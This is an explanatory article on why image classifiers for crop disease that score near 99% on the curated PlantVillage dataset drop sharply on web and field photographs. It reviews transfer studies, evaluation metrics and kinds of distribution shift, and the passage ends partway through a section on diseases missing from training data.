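# What lab-to-field failures in agricultural AI reveal about robustness evaluation

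## How image models diagnose crop disease and how they are tested

Image-based crop disease diagnosis uses a computer program to identify a plant's disease from a photograph, usually of a single leaf. Most of these programs are now neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples. They score very well on the curated image collections that researchers share, but often much worse on other photographs. For example, in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) reported accuracy above 99% on images from the same collection as their training data, but about 31% on images from online sources. This drop raises the question of when a good test score predicts good performance in use.

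### Why farmers want a diagnosis from a photograph

The world loses 20–40% of its food production to pests and diseases, according to a United Nations estimate that Boulent, Foucher and colleagues (2019) cite in *Convolutional Neural Networks for the Automatic Identification of Plant Diseases*. A farmer who knows which disease is in the field can treat only the plants that need it, at the right time. Farmers traditionally get that knowledge from extension agents, who visit farms to train and advise them, but these agents are scarce. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts the ratio in most countries at one agent per 1,000 to 2,000 farmers.

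Smartphones seemed to offer a way around the shortage. In *An open access repository of images on plant health*, Hughes and Salathé (2015) expected there to be five billion smartphones by 2020, and wrote that smallholders routinely lose 80–100% of a given crop to pests and diseases. According to Penn State, Hughes's university, they planned an app that would let farmers photograph an infected plant and immediately get a diagnosis and treatment advice.

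A leaf does not always carry enough information to diagnose the plant. On tomatoes, early blight, septoria leaf spot and bacterial spot all produce small brown lesions across the leaf. *Deep learning networks-based tomato disease and pest detection* adds that an untrained eye could mistake the slightly curled leaves of a viral infection for healthy ones. Yellowing may come from a virus, a fungus or a lack of nutrients, and *A New Deep Learning-based Dynamic Paradigm Towards Open-World Plant Disease Detection* points out that these may need entirely different treatments.

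*A few-shot learning method for tobacco abnormality identification* reports that many diseases look the same at first infection and differ only later. More than half of the tobacco images gathered for that work showed several diseases at once, and a model that gives one answer per photograph cannot identify them all. The spore pustules of the two wheat rusts in *YOLOv5s-Based Image Identification of Stripe Rust and Leaf Rust on Wheat* may change colour and shape over the season. Some diseases never show on the upper side of the leaf. Mohanty and colleagues accept that laboratory tests will always be more reliable than a judgement from visible symptoms, so even a model that read photographs perfectly would make mistakes.

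### The PlantVillage dataset

PlantVillage began as a website where growers asked questions about sick plants. Its founders, Hughes and Salathé, used the same name for a collection of 54,309 leaf photographs from 14 crops that they released through the site. Two technicians took most of the photographs at research stations associated with American universities. They picked leaves from trial plots where the crop had one disease, laid each leaf on grey or black paper, and typically photographed it four to seven times with the same Sony compact camera, turning the leaf between shots. The team then cropped out much of the background and rotated the images so that every leaf tip pointed upwards. Plant pathologists diagnosed the diseases in the field. In many cases they had infected the plants themselves, so there was little doubt about those labels.

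Photographs like these, of one detached leaf on a plain background, are called laboratory images. The name is slightly misleading here, because the technicians worked outdoors, in sun and under cloud, to capture a range of light. A field image shows the plant where it grows, with whatever is behind it.

Each image has one of 38 labels, which pair a crop with a condition, such as "apple, scab" or "apple, healthy". Twenty-six labels name a disease (counting mite damage as one) and 12 mark healthy leaves. Class sizes range from 152 images, for healthy potato leaves, to 5,507, for orange leaves with the bacterial disease huanglongbing. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) reports that 33.44% of the images are of tomato.

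For five crops in the collection, a program can give the right diagnosis just by recognising the crop, because all the blueberry, raspberry and soybean leaves are healthy and all the orange and squash leaves are diseased. These crops make up 26% of the images.

Users of PlantVillage do not always know its make-up. *ConvGeM-next*, a May 2026 paper, describes the dataset as balanced and its lighting as fixed, but the number of images varies by class, and Hughes and Salathé themselves reported that the lighting varied.

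PlantVillage became the standard benchmark largely because nothing comparable existed. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, listed seven public collections, the second largest of which held 4,407 images of coffee leaves. PlantVillage was also free to use under an open licence and had expert labels, and within a year Mohanty and colleagues had published a score for others to beat. A systematic review, *Plant Diseases recognition on images using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found it in 45 of 121 studies, and *Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection* (2025) still called it the most widely used dataset in the field. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition*, ran several models on it and found that all of them scored close to the maximum, so the benchmark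 can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

Copies of the PlantVillage dataset differ in size. Mohanty and colleagues used 54,306 images and Noyan used 54,305, while *Multi-output Deep-Supervised Classifier Chains for Plant Pathology* (2025) mentions a 2019 release enlarged to 61,486 by adding altered versions of existing images. Two scores reported on PlantVillage may therefore be based on different sets of images.

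### How a network learns to classify leaves

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Mohanty and colleagues shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, or 196,608 numbers per image. A convolutional neural network turns these numbers into a diagnosis through a stack of layers. Its basic tool is the filter, a small grid of weights, perhaps three by three. The network lays the filter over each patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark edge beside a light area. The network then discards negative sums and keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to these responses, so later layers can detect combinations of edges, such as a spot with a pale rim.

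The last layer produces one number, z(k), for each class k. The softmax function converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The share for class k is e^(z(k)) divided by the sum of e^z over all 38 classes. The class with the largest share is the network's answer, and people often interpret that share as the network's confidence.

At the start the weights are random and so are the answers. Training corrects them in a loop:

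1. The program takes a small batch of labelled images and computes the network's shares for each.
2. It measures the error with a loss function, commonly the negative logarithm of the share that the network gave to the correct class. A share of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a share of 0.01 costs 4.6.
3. It calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.
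4. It repeats this with the next batch until it has gone through all the training images, and then starts again.

Mohanty and colleagues went through their training images 30 times. For GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network with about five million weights, they used batches of 24 images, which comes to about 54,000 weight updates when 80% of the collection is used for training. The only guidance is each image's label. Nobody marks where the lesion is, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

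Most researchers start with a pretrained network instead of random weights. The network has already learned a different task from far more data, usually sorting 1.2 million everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, so its early filters respond to edges and textures that are useful for almost any picture. Researchers replace the last layer with one for their own classes and continue training on leaf images, adjusting either all the weights (fine-tuning) or only those in the new layer. Of the 19 studies that Boulent and colleagues reviewed, 15 used pretrained networks.

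Pretraining helps most when leaf images are few. With a fifth of PlantVillage for training, GoogLeNet reached 98.21% accuracy after pretraining and 94.29% without it. With four fifths, the difference shrank to about one percentage point. Newer models, like that of Li and colleagues, often use a vision transformer, with much the same training loop. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others.

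A network with millions of weights can overfit, which means it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't hold for other images. Researchers therefore set some images aside before training, usually at random. An 80–20 split into a training set and a test set is common. Li and colleagues split their images into three parts of 70%, 15% and 15%, and divided each class separately so that rare classes appeared in every part. Researchers use the additional part, the validation set, to choose settings that the training loop does not adjust, such as the size of each step. Because they keep whatever settings do best on the validation images, the score on those images overstates the model's performance, and the final score should come from test images that played no part in any choice. Boulent and colleagues found no such test set in 11 of the 19 studies they reviewed.

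### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on the images set aside for testing. Every image counts equally, so the figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model sorts 100 potato leaves into three classes, with the following invented results.

| True condition | Answer: healthy | Answer: early blight | Answer: late blight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
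| Healthy | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Early blight | 3 | 36 | 1 | 40 |
| Late blight | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 45 | 5 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 45 + 36 + 4 = 85, so accuracy is 85%. Recall, computed along a row, is the share of real cases that the model finds. Precision, computed down a column, is the share of reported cases that are real. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low.

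| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 45/50 = 0.90 | 45/50 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Early blight | 36/45 = 0.80 | 36/40 = 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Late blight | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.53 |

Macro-F1, the plain average of the three F1 scores, is 0.76. It is well below the 85% accuracy because late blight gets a third of the weight in macro-F1 but makes up only a tenth of the images. The accuracy alone doesn't show that the model misses six of every ten cases of late blight, the disease behind the Irish potato famine. The imbalance is more extreme in PlantVillage, where a model that got every healthy potato leaf wrong and everything else right would lose less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy across the whole collection, but at least 2.6 points of macro-F1.

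A score also needs a baseline. Random guessing among k classes is right 1/k of the time on average, which is 2.6% for PlantVillage's 38 classes and 33.3% for three classes. A score of 40% is therefore fifteen times chance with 38 classes but only slightly above chance with three. When some classes have more images than others, always choosing the most common class gives a higher baseline. That strategy scores 10% on PlantVillage as a whole and 46% on its potato leaves, where early and late blight have 1,000 images each. Growers normally know what crop they have planted, so a baseline for that crop's classes alone is often fairer.

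### What a held-out score estimates

Call D the whole process that produced a collection: the research stations and their plots, the camera, the paper, the habits of the technicians, the choice of diseases and the number of leaves of each. Held-out accuracy estimates the probability that the model will correctly label one more image drawn from D. For that purpose it is an excellent instrument. A fifth of PlantVillage is about 10,860 images, and if a model gets 99% of them right, the standard error, √(a(1 − a)/n), with a the accuracy and n the number of images, is about 0.1 percentage points. (The formula assumes that the images are independent of one another, which repeated shots of the same leaf put in doubt.)

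The small margin accounts only for chance in which images fell into the test set. A farmer's photographs may differ from those images in several ways, with a different phone, a leaf still on the plant and perhaps an earlier stage of the disease, and the margin does not limit how far accuracy on them may be from accuracy on D. Hughes and Salathé described machine learning as finding patterns in one dataset in order to draw inferences in "another, similar dataset". A random split guarantees that the training and test sets are similar, but the similarity of a farmer's photographs is an assumption that somebody has to check.

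Robustness evaluation tests whether a model's performance holds up when conditions change. The evaluator keeps the trained model fixed and chooses a change to test, such as a new camera, natural backgrounds, or farms that contributed no training images. The evaluator then gathers labelled images that reflect the change and computes the same metrics as before. The result applies only to the change tested, since a model may perform well with a new camera and fail on a new farm. A lower score can also have causes other than a fragile model. The new images may be harder for anyone to diagnose, their labels may be less reliable, or the set of classes may differ, which can change the score expected from guessing.

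Boulent and colleagues argue that images simply split off from the training collection should not be called a test set, because a model for farmers has to work in different fields and under different conditions. Only 2 of the 19 studies they reviewed used explicitly independent test images. As a modest remedy, they suggest taking the test photographs on a different plot. Noyan goes further, asking researchers to report the model's performance on a separate collection that matches its intended use.

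## Measured drops from curated images to other photographs

Researchers compare curated images with other photographs in two ways. In a transfer test, they train a model on one collection and test it on another, which resembles training an app on laboratory images and then giving it to farmers. In a separate-training comparison, they train one model per collection and test each on held-out images from its own collection. This can show that field images are harder to classify, but it doesn't measure how well a laboratory-trained model would classify them. Later papers sometimes present a separate-training comparison as if it were a transfer test.

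### The web-image test by Mohanty and colleagues

Mohanty and colleagues trained 60 versions of their PlantVillage model, varying the network, the starting weights, the share of images used for training and the treatment of the images (colour, greyscale or with the background removed). The best version, a pretrained GoogLeNet trained on 80% of the colour images, classified 99.35% of the held-out images correctly.

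For photographs taken under other conditions, they turned to the internet. In their preprint of April 2016, Mohanty and colleagues used 121 images from Bing Image Search, which one of the three authors had checked by eye. The published article adds a second set of 119 images and a second source, IPM Images, an online picture library on pest management. The model was right for 31.40% of the first set and 31.69% of the second, against 2.6% for random guessing among all 38 labels. The correct label was among its five highest-ranked answers for 52.89% and 65.61% of the images, compared with 13.2% for five random guesses. (The first set's 31.40% is 38 images out of 121. Neither figure for the second set matches a whole number of images out of 119, so there is probably a small error in the published numbers.)

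The images in this test came from the web, though people often describe them as farmers' photographs, perhaps because the article refers to "real world datasets". The one example that Mohanty and colleagues print, an apple leaf with cedar rust, comes from a slide series by Clemson University and the US extension service. Someone choosing a teaching slide may prefer a textbook case, which is easier to diagnose than a typical sick leaf. Other web images may be harder to diagnose than a farmer's, for example because they are small or show the plant from far away. The model's accuracy on farmers' photographs could therefore be higher or lower than 31%.

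The 31.4% accuracy on the first set's 121 images also has a wide margin of error. The standard error is √(0.314 × 0.686/121), or 4.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 40%. Even the top of that range is almost 60 points below the held-out score, so chance can't explain the drop. But the set averages fewer than four images per class, too few to show which diseases the model recognised well.

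Mohanty and colleagues also seem to have picked their best model using the same web images they scored it on. They report that a model trained on images without backgrounds did best on the first set, and one trained on colour images did best on the second. Had they chosen by held-out accuracy, they would have used the colour model for both sets, since it scored 99.35% against 99.24%. The familiar drop "from 99.35% to 31.40%" therefore compares scores from two different models.

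Choosing the best version by its score on the test images inflates that score, as it would on a validation set. If all 60 versions had the same true accuracy and made independent errors, the best would score about 2.3 standard errors above that accuracy on average, or roughly ten points. The actual inflation was probably smaller, since models trained on the same leaves make many of the same mistakes. Any inflation makes the measured drop smaller than the true one.

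The abstract of the preprint gives the 31.4% alongside the 99.35%. The abstract of the published article gives only the 99.35%.

Mohanty and colleagues also tested the model with the crop given, so it chose only among that crop's conditions. They excluded crops with a single class, where the answer would be trivial, and then repeated the test without crops with two classes.

| Web set | Classes and crops included | Guessing | Model |
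|---|---|---|---|
| 121 images | 33 classes, 9 crops | 22.5% | 47.8% |
| 121 images | 25 classes, 5 crops | 17.9% | 41.1% |
| 119 images | 13 classes, 4 crops | 31.4% | 54.5% |
| 119 images | 11 classes, 3 crops | 28.8% | 48.5% |

Giving the crop raises accuracy, but it also raises the baseline, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. An adjusted score, (a − c)/(1 − c), corrects for this, where a is the accuracy and c is the baseline. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. On the first set, giving the crop raised accuracy from 31.4% to 47.8%, but the adjusted score only rose from 0.30 to 0.33, so most of the gain came from the task being easier. Even that small rise depends on the choice of baseline. The preprint's baseline for the same 33 classes is 27.3%, which gives an adjusted score of 0.28, slightly lower than without the crop.

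### Transfer between laboratory and field images

Ferentinos (2018), in *Deep learning models for plant disease detection and diagnosis*, tested transfer between laboratory and field images in both directions, using 87,848 photographs in 58 classes. His best network reached 99.53% accuracy when the training and test sets both contained both types of image. Accuracy was about 33% when he trained on laboratory images alone and tested on field images, and about 66% when he trained on field images and tested on laboratory images.

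Adding field images to a test set isn't enough to reveal the problem. The network scored 99.53% on a test set that included them when it had also trained on field images from the same collection. The difference between the two directions is plausible because field images vary more in light and background, and a model trained on that variation may also handle plain backgrounds well.

A September 2026 benchmark, *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026), found a similar asymmetry in rice. It used three collections with 5,419 images in total. Paul describes one, RiceLeafBD, as laboratory images on a white background, although its creators call it a "real-field" dataset in its title. The other two, Dhan-Shomadhan and a collection from the Bangladesh Rice Research Institute (BRRI), contain field images. Paul trained three kinds of network on each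 collection and tested them on each of the other two, giving six directions of transfer.

Within a single collection, macro-F1 averaged 0.901 on RiceLeafBD, 0.618 on Dhan-Shomadhan and 0.638 on BRRI, for an overall mean of 0.719. Across collections the mean was 0.436, which Paul describes as a 39% relative drop.

That percentage understates the failure, because the transfer task was also easier. The within-collection models had to distinguish all the classes in their collection, seven in the case of RiceLeafBD. The transfer models only had to distinguish the classes shared by both collections, which numbered two in four of the six directions and three in the other two. If the classes are equally common, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of 0.5 with two classes and 0.33 with three, which averages 0.44 over the six directions. Unequal classes would lower this somewhat. On average, then, the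 transferred models did about as well as random guessing.

Models trained on RiceLeafBD scored 0.37 on BRRI, while models trained on BRRI scored 0.60 on RiceLeafBD. Both tests had only two classes, healthy leaves and leaves with tungro, a viral disease. The models trained on RiceLeafBD therefore did worse than guessing on BRRI, even though RiceLeafBD had the highest within-collection score. Part of the difference between the two directions may come from the test images, since RiceLeafBD is the easier collection to classify.

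### PlantDoc, a larger set of web images

For *PlantDoc*, Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) wanted a bigger collection of photographs from outside the laboratory. Fieldwork would have taken too much effort, so they searched Google Images and Ecosia for the names of PlantVillage's 38 classes and downloaded about 20,900 images. Four people sorted these using the source websites and reference material from the American Phytopathological Society, and two people checked each image. They removed laboratory images and classes with fewer than 50 images, which left 2,598 images of 13 species in 27 classes, 17 diseased and 10 healthy. They also drew a box around each leaf and cropped the images to these boxes to make a second collection of 9,216 single-leaf images.

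Later papers give contradictory accounts of where PlantDoc's photographs come from. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) says they come from natural scenes, while Krishna, Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Leaf Disease Detection Using Deep Learning*, say that most come from controlled environments. The safest description is web images of varied origin.

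The labels are a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked expertise in plant disease and that some labels may be wrong, for instance where tomato bacterial spot looks like septoria leaf spot. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation* reports removing duplicate images that appeared in different classes, so at least one label in each pair was presumably wrong or incomplete. Hilal and colleagues note that PlantDoc includes fruits and other plant parts. According to Krishna and colleagues, many training images in the "apple leaf" class show whole apples, while the test images are close-ups of leaves.

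Singh and colleagues tested three networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained each on PlantVillage, on PlantDoc, or on both in sequence. They evaluated the PlantVillage-only models on all of PlantDoc and the others on a held-out fifth of it.

| Network and test images | PlantVillage only | PlantDoc only | PlantVillage, then PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, whole images | 15.08% | 13.74% | 29.73% |
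| VGG16, single leaves | 19.73% | 44.52% | 60.41% |
| InceptionV3, single leaves | 30.78% | 46.67% | 62.06% |
| InceptionResNetV2, single leaves | 39.87% | 49.04% | 70.53% |

Singh and colleagues report no held-out PlantVillage score for these networks, so the 15.08% can't be read as a drop from 99%, and the size of the drop is unknown. The network trained on PlantDoc did no better on whole images, scoring 13.74%, so a mismatch between collections can't be the main reason for a score that low. Singh and colleagues also shrank every image to 100 by 100 pixels, which probably contributed. Krishna and colleagues used a newer network and images of 224 by 224 pixels, and reached 73.31% on held-out PlantDoc images.

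The single-leaf results are better evidence of a transfer problem. InceptionResNetV2 scored 39.87% after training on PlantVillage and 70.53% after further training on PlantDoc leaves. If wrong labels or unreadable photographs had caused the whole shortfall, the extra training could not have recovered those 31 points. (The 70.53% may be somewhat too high if leaves from one photograph ended up in both the training and test sets.)

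Newer networks have transferred better. *GreenAid* (Talaat, Tawfik and Shaban, 2026), a paper on a diagnosis app, cites another team's results for two models trained on PlantVillage and tested on PlantDoc. A standard vision transformer scored 48%, and a modified one scored 68%. Scores for this transfer therefore range from 15% to 68%, depending on the network and how the images were prepared.

Krishna and colleagues also report a case in which the score did not drop on new images. They collected about 3,000 more images in 16 classes from Google Images and other online sources. Their PlantDoc-trained model scored 76.77% on these, compared with 73.31% on held-out PlantDoc images. The new images came from much the same kind of source as the training images, and the smaller number of classes may have left out some difficult ones.

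### Models trained separately on each collection

*GreenAid* presents three seemingly comparable scores, 99.69% on PlantVillage, 83% on FieldPlant and 60% on PlantDoc, as a "full degradation spectrum" from the laboratory to the field. It credits them to Krishna and colleagues, whose models used only PlantDoc and other web images. The scores actually come from *A Robust Ensemble Model for Plant Disease Detection Using Deep Learning Architectures* (Zubair, Saleh and colleagues, 2025), which combined three pretrained networks into one model.

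FieldPlant contains 5,170 field images from plantations. Plant pathologists supervised the labelling of 8,629 individual leaves in 27 classes, so its labels should be more reliable than PlantDoc's. Zubair and colleagues removed some of the classes, including those with fewer than 50 images, then divided each of the three collections into its own training, validation and test sets. The 83% therefore came from a model trained on FieldPlant, and the 60% from a model trained on PlantDoc. The study did not test any laboratory-trained model on field or web images, so the differences of 17 and 40 points do not measure how much accuracy such a model would lose on them.

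Zubair and colleagues report that validation accuracy levelled off at around 60% on FieldPlant and at 65–70% on PlantDoc. The test scores are in the opposite order, and the FieldPlant test score of 83% is about 23 points higher than the validation score. These discrepancies are unexplained, so the 83% is hard to rely on, even as a measure of how difficult FieldPlant is.

Fenu and Malloci (2022), in *Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification*, made a more careful comparison by matching laboratory and field collections by crop and condition, with equal numbers of images per class within each collection. The apple classes were healthy, scab and cedar rust, each with 630 laboratory images and 516 field images. The coffee classes were healthy and rust, each with 684 laboratory images and 602 field images. They appear to have trained and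 tested models within each collection.

| Network | Apple: laboratory | Apple: field | Coffee: laboratory | Coffee: field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 99.57% | 82.57% | 99.31% | 82.90% |
| InceptionV2 | 98.06% | 81.94% | 97.23% | 85.36% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.35% | 87.31% | 99.31% | 87.02% |
| ResNet50 | 92.67% | 54.41% | 83.39% | 67.40% |
| VGG16 | 97.84% | 70.11% | 96.54% | 79.83% |

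Every network was less accurate on field images, by 12 to 17 points for coffee and 12 to 38 points for apple. The classes matched and each model was tested on images like those it had trained on, so these gaps suggest how much accuracy a model can lose solely because field images are harder to classify. When a model trained on curated images is tested on field images, the drop in accuracy includes this loss as well as any loss from the change of collection.

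Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing practicality of deep learning for crop disease identification under field conditions*, assembled images of 14 diseases of apple, potato and tomato. Their networks averaged 98.22% accuracy under laboratory conditions, 91.76% under mixed conditions and 71.55% under field conditions. It is unclear from the abstract whether the models tested on field images were trained on laboratory images or whether models were trained separately for each condition. The 27-point gap between laboratory and field accuracy could therefore reflect poor transfer, harder images or both. The choice of network made much less difference than the conditions, with field accuracy ranging from 68.56% to 73.81% across networks.

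### Why the drops do not share one scale

*GreenAid* shows the risk of reducing these results to a single number. Its model scored 98.74% on PlantVillage, and Talaat and colleagues expect accuracy to be 12 to 20 points lower in the field. Yet the same paper cites a transfer loss of about 31 points, and Mohanty and colleagues found a loss of 68 points in their test. No single correction fits all of these cases, partly because the figures measure different things.

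The tasks differ even when the disease names match. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation* identifies 21 classes shared between PlantVillage, which has 38, and PlantDoc, which has 27. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) harmonised the labels of several grape collections and still found that scores fell sharply between them. They conclude that collections with the same disease labels may not represent the same recognition task. For example, one may show advanced symptoms on a single leaf, and another the first spots on a whole vine.

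The scores also have different baselines. MobileNetV2 scored about 87% on field images of both apple and coffee, but the apple task had three classes and the coffee task two. Adjusted for chance, the scores are 0.81 for apple and 0.74 for coffee. This adjustment works for accuracy but doesn't convert it into macro-F1, so Paul's macro-F1 of 0.436 is not equivalent to an accuracy of 43.6%.

Wrong labels in a test set limit how high a model can score, and nobody has measured that limit for most of these collections. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that diagnoses every plant correctly will score only 90%. Because PlantDoc's labels, unlike PlantVillage's, don't come from pathologists, some of the drop in accuracy from PlantVillage to PlantDoc may come from correct answers being marked wrong. To find out how much, researchers could ask several pathologists to label the same test images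 independently and score their answers against the existing labels.

### What the results support

Differences in baselines and labels can't plausibly explain the largest drops in accuracy. In the tests by Mohanty and colleagues and by Ferentinos, models trained on laboratory photographs had near-perfect held-out scores but were right about a third of the time on other photographs. In the rice benchmark, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. A held-out score above 99% is therefore no evidence that a model will work on photographs from another source.

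Krishna and colleagues' model kept its accuracy on new web images that resembled its training images, so the losses are not inevitable. In the other cases, where accuracy fell, the training and test photographs came from very different settings. The losses may therefore depend on how closely the test images resemble the training images, but none of these studies varied that resemblance step by step while keeping the classes and labels fixed.

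These results also don't estimate accuracy on farms. The photographs came from search engines, picture libraries and research collections, and none of the studies measured a model while farmers were using it.

The table gives the main results. "Transfer" means that the model was trained on one collection and tested on another, and "separate" means that each collection had its own model.

| Study | Comparison | Metric | Guessing | Own collection or laboratory images | Other images |
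|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | Transfer, PlantVillage to 121 web images | Accuracy | 2.6% | 99.24% | 31.40% |
| Mohanty and colleagues | Transfer, PlantVillage to 119 web images | Accuracy | 2.6% | 99.35% | 31.69% |
| Ferentinos | Transfer, laboratory to field | Accuracy | At least 1.7% | 99.53% (both types mixed) | About 33% |
| Singh and colleagues | Transfer, PlantVillage to PlantDoc leaves | Accuracy | 2.6–3.7% | None reported | 19.73–39.87% |
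| Paul | Transfer between rice collections | Macro-F1 | About 0.44 (transfer) | 0.719 | 0.436 |
| Krishna and colleagues | Transfer, PlantDoc to other web images | Accuracy | 3.7% | 73.31% | 76.77% |
| Fenu and Malloci | Separate, apple (MobileNetV2) | Accuracy | 33.3% | 99.35% | 87.31% |
| Fenu and Malloci | Separate, coffee (MobileNetV2) | Accuracy | 50% | 99.31% | 87.02% |
| Zubair and colleagues | Separate, PlantVillage and FieldPlant | Accuracy | 2.6%; at least 3.7% | 99.69% | 83% |
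| Zubair and colleagues | Separate, PlantVillage and PlantDoc | Accuracy | 2.6%; 3.7% | 99.69% | 60% |
| Tian and colleagues | Laboratory and field, training unspecified | Accuracy | About 7% | 98.22% | 71.55% |

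## Kinds of distribution shift between test bench and farm

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that researchers use to train or test a model and the data that the model receives in use. The drop from 99% to 31% on web images probably combines several such differences, including new backgrounds, other stages of disease and a different mix of crops. Separating them is useful because they have different remedies. For example, simple arithmetic can correct for a disease being rarer on farms than in the test set, but it can't enable a model to name a disease that is missing from its list of answers.

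### Four kinds of shift

Let x be a photograph and y the true condition of the plant in it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of photograph and condition in the research collection, and Q(x, y) does the same for the farm. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. There are two equivalent ways to split a joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

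P(x) describes which photographs people take, and P(y | x) is the probability of each condition given a photograph. P(y) is the prevalence of each condition, and P(x | y) describes what photographs of each condition look like. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that splitting the joint distribution into P(y) and P(x | y) is convenient when the task is to predict causes from effects. Diagnosis is such a task, because the disease causes the symptoms.

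| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Farm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | Farmers use cheaper phones and leave the leaf on the plant, but each photograph still indicates the same disease |
| Prevalence (label) shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Half the leaves in the collection have blight and 2% of those on the farm do, but blighted leaves look the same |
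| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | Two advisory services disagree on how many spots make a leaf "diseased", so the same leaf gets different labels |
| Unknown classes | The list of possible conditions | Possibly everything else | A virus reaches the district after researchers have trained the model |

The definitions of covariate, label and concept shift follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). *Embracing limited and imperfect training datasets*, a review of plant disease recognition, treats unknown classes separately from changes in the images, but says the two are likely to occur together often. *Open Set Self and Across Domain Adaptation for Tomato Disease Recognition* explains that this can happen because farms growing the same crop can differ in their diseases as well as in light and background.

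Photographs without diagnoses don't always show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose 10% of the leaves in a collection have brown spots, compared with 30% in a farm's photographs. The disease may be more common on the farm, which is a prevalence shift, and a spotted leaf is more likely to be diseased there than in the collection. Or the farmer may photograph spotted leaves more often, which is a covariate shift, and a spotted leaf is equally likely to be diseased in both sets. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish these two kinds.

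Real shifts also tend to combine several kinds. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies a form that combines covariate and label shift, because critics have found each too simple on its own for common tasks. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) shows that this combined form cannot be fully identified without labels from the new setting or further assumptions. Mixed shifts also occur between fields. In *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025), which uses 223,073 images from 23 fields, the training and test fields differ in the look of the leaves, the background and the symptoms.

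The pattern of errors sometimes suggests which kind of shift is responsible. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on PlantVillage that first predicts the crop and then the disease. Its macro-F1 for disease fell from 99.07% on held-out images to 12.88% on PlantDoc's web images. Its macro-F1 for the crop alone fell almost as far, from 99.67% to 24.11%. Milder symptoms or rarer diseases are unlikely to make a model mistake a tomato leaf for an apple leaf, so most of this drop probably comes from differences in the general appearance of the photographs.

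### Prevalence and false alarms

A model can recognise a disease as well on the farm as it did in testing and still be much less useful there, because the disease is rarer. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of diseased plants (its sensitivity, or recall) and 95% of healthy plants (its specificity). Half of the 1,000 test images show diseased plants. On the farm, 2% of plants are diseased, and the farmer photographs 1,000 plants at random.

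| | Test set | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased plants | 500 | 20 |
| Healthy plants | 500 | 980 |
| True alarms | 475 | 19 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are true (precision) | 95% | 28% |

With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence π, precision is sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)). Most alarms on the farm are false because there are so many healthy plants to misclassify. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, which is 95% in both settings. On the farm, a program that always answered "healthy" would score 98%. To restore precision to 95% with the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

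The share of alarms that are true depends on the prevalence of disease among the photographed plants. This will often be higher than the prevalence in the field, because farmers are more likely to photograph plants that look sick. If 20% of the photographed plants were diseased, about 83% of the alarms would be true, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

If researchers know the prevalence of the disease on the farm, they can correct the model's outputs without retraining it. They multiply the score for each class by its prevalence on the farm divided by its prevalence in training, then rescale the results to add up to 1. After training on equal numbers of healthy and diseased leaves, a score of 0.95 for "diseased" becomes 0.28 at a prevalence of 2%. The correction works only if the original scores were accurate probabilities and diseased leaves look the same in both settings. If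 the prevalence on the farm is unknown, algorithms such as the one Tasche generalises can estimate it from unlabelled images, but they also need assumptions about what has stayed the same.

### Diseases missing from the training set

A standard classifier has no way to answer "none of these", so a leaf with an unfamiliar disease still gets a familiar name.

One remedy is to train on more of the things a camera might encounter. Fuentes, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Accuracy of Tomato Plant Disease Diagnosis Based on Deep Learning*, built a detector for five tomato diseases in Korean greenhouses. They trained one version on those diseases alone and another with nine extra classes, including healthy leaves, whiteflies, magnesium deficiency and background. The extra classes reduced the average rate of confusion between a target disease and the other nine classes from 8.4% to 3.8%.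 (The article gives 42.2% and 19.0%, but these are sums over the five diseases.)

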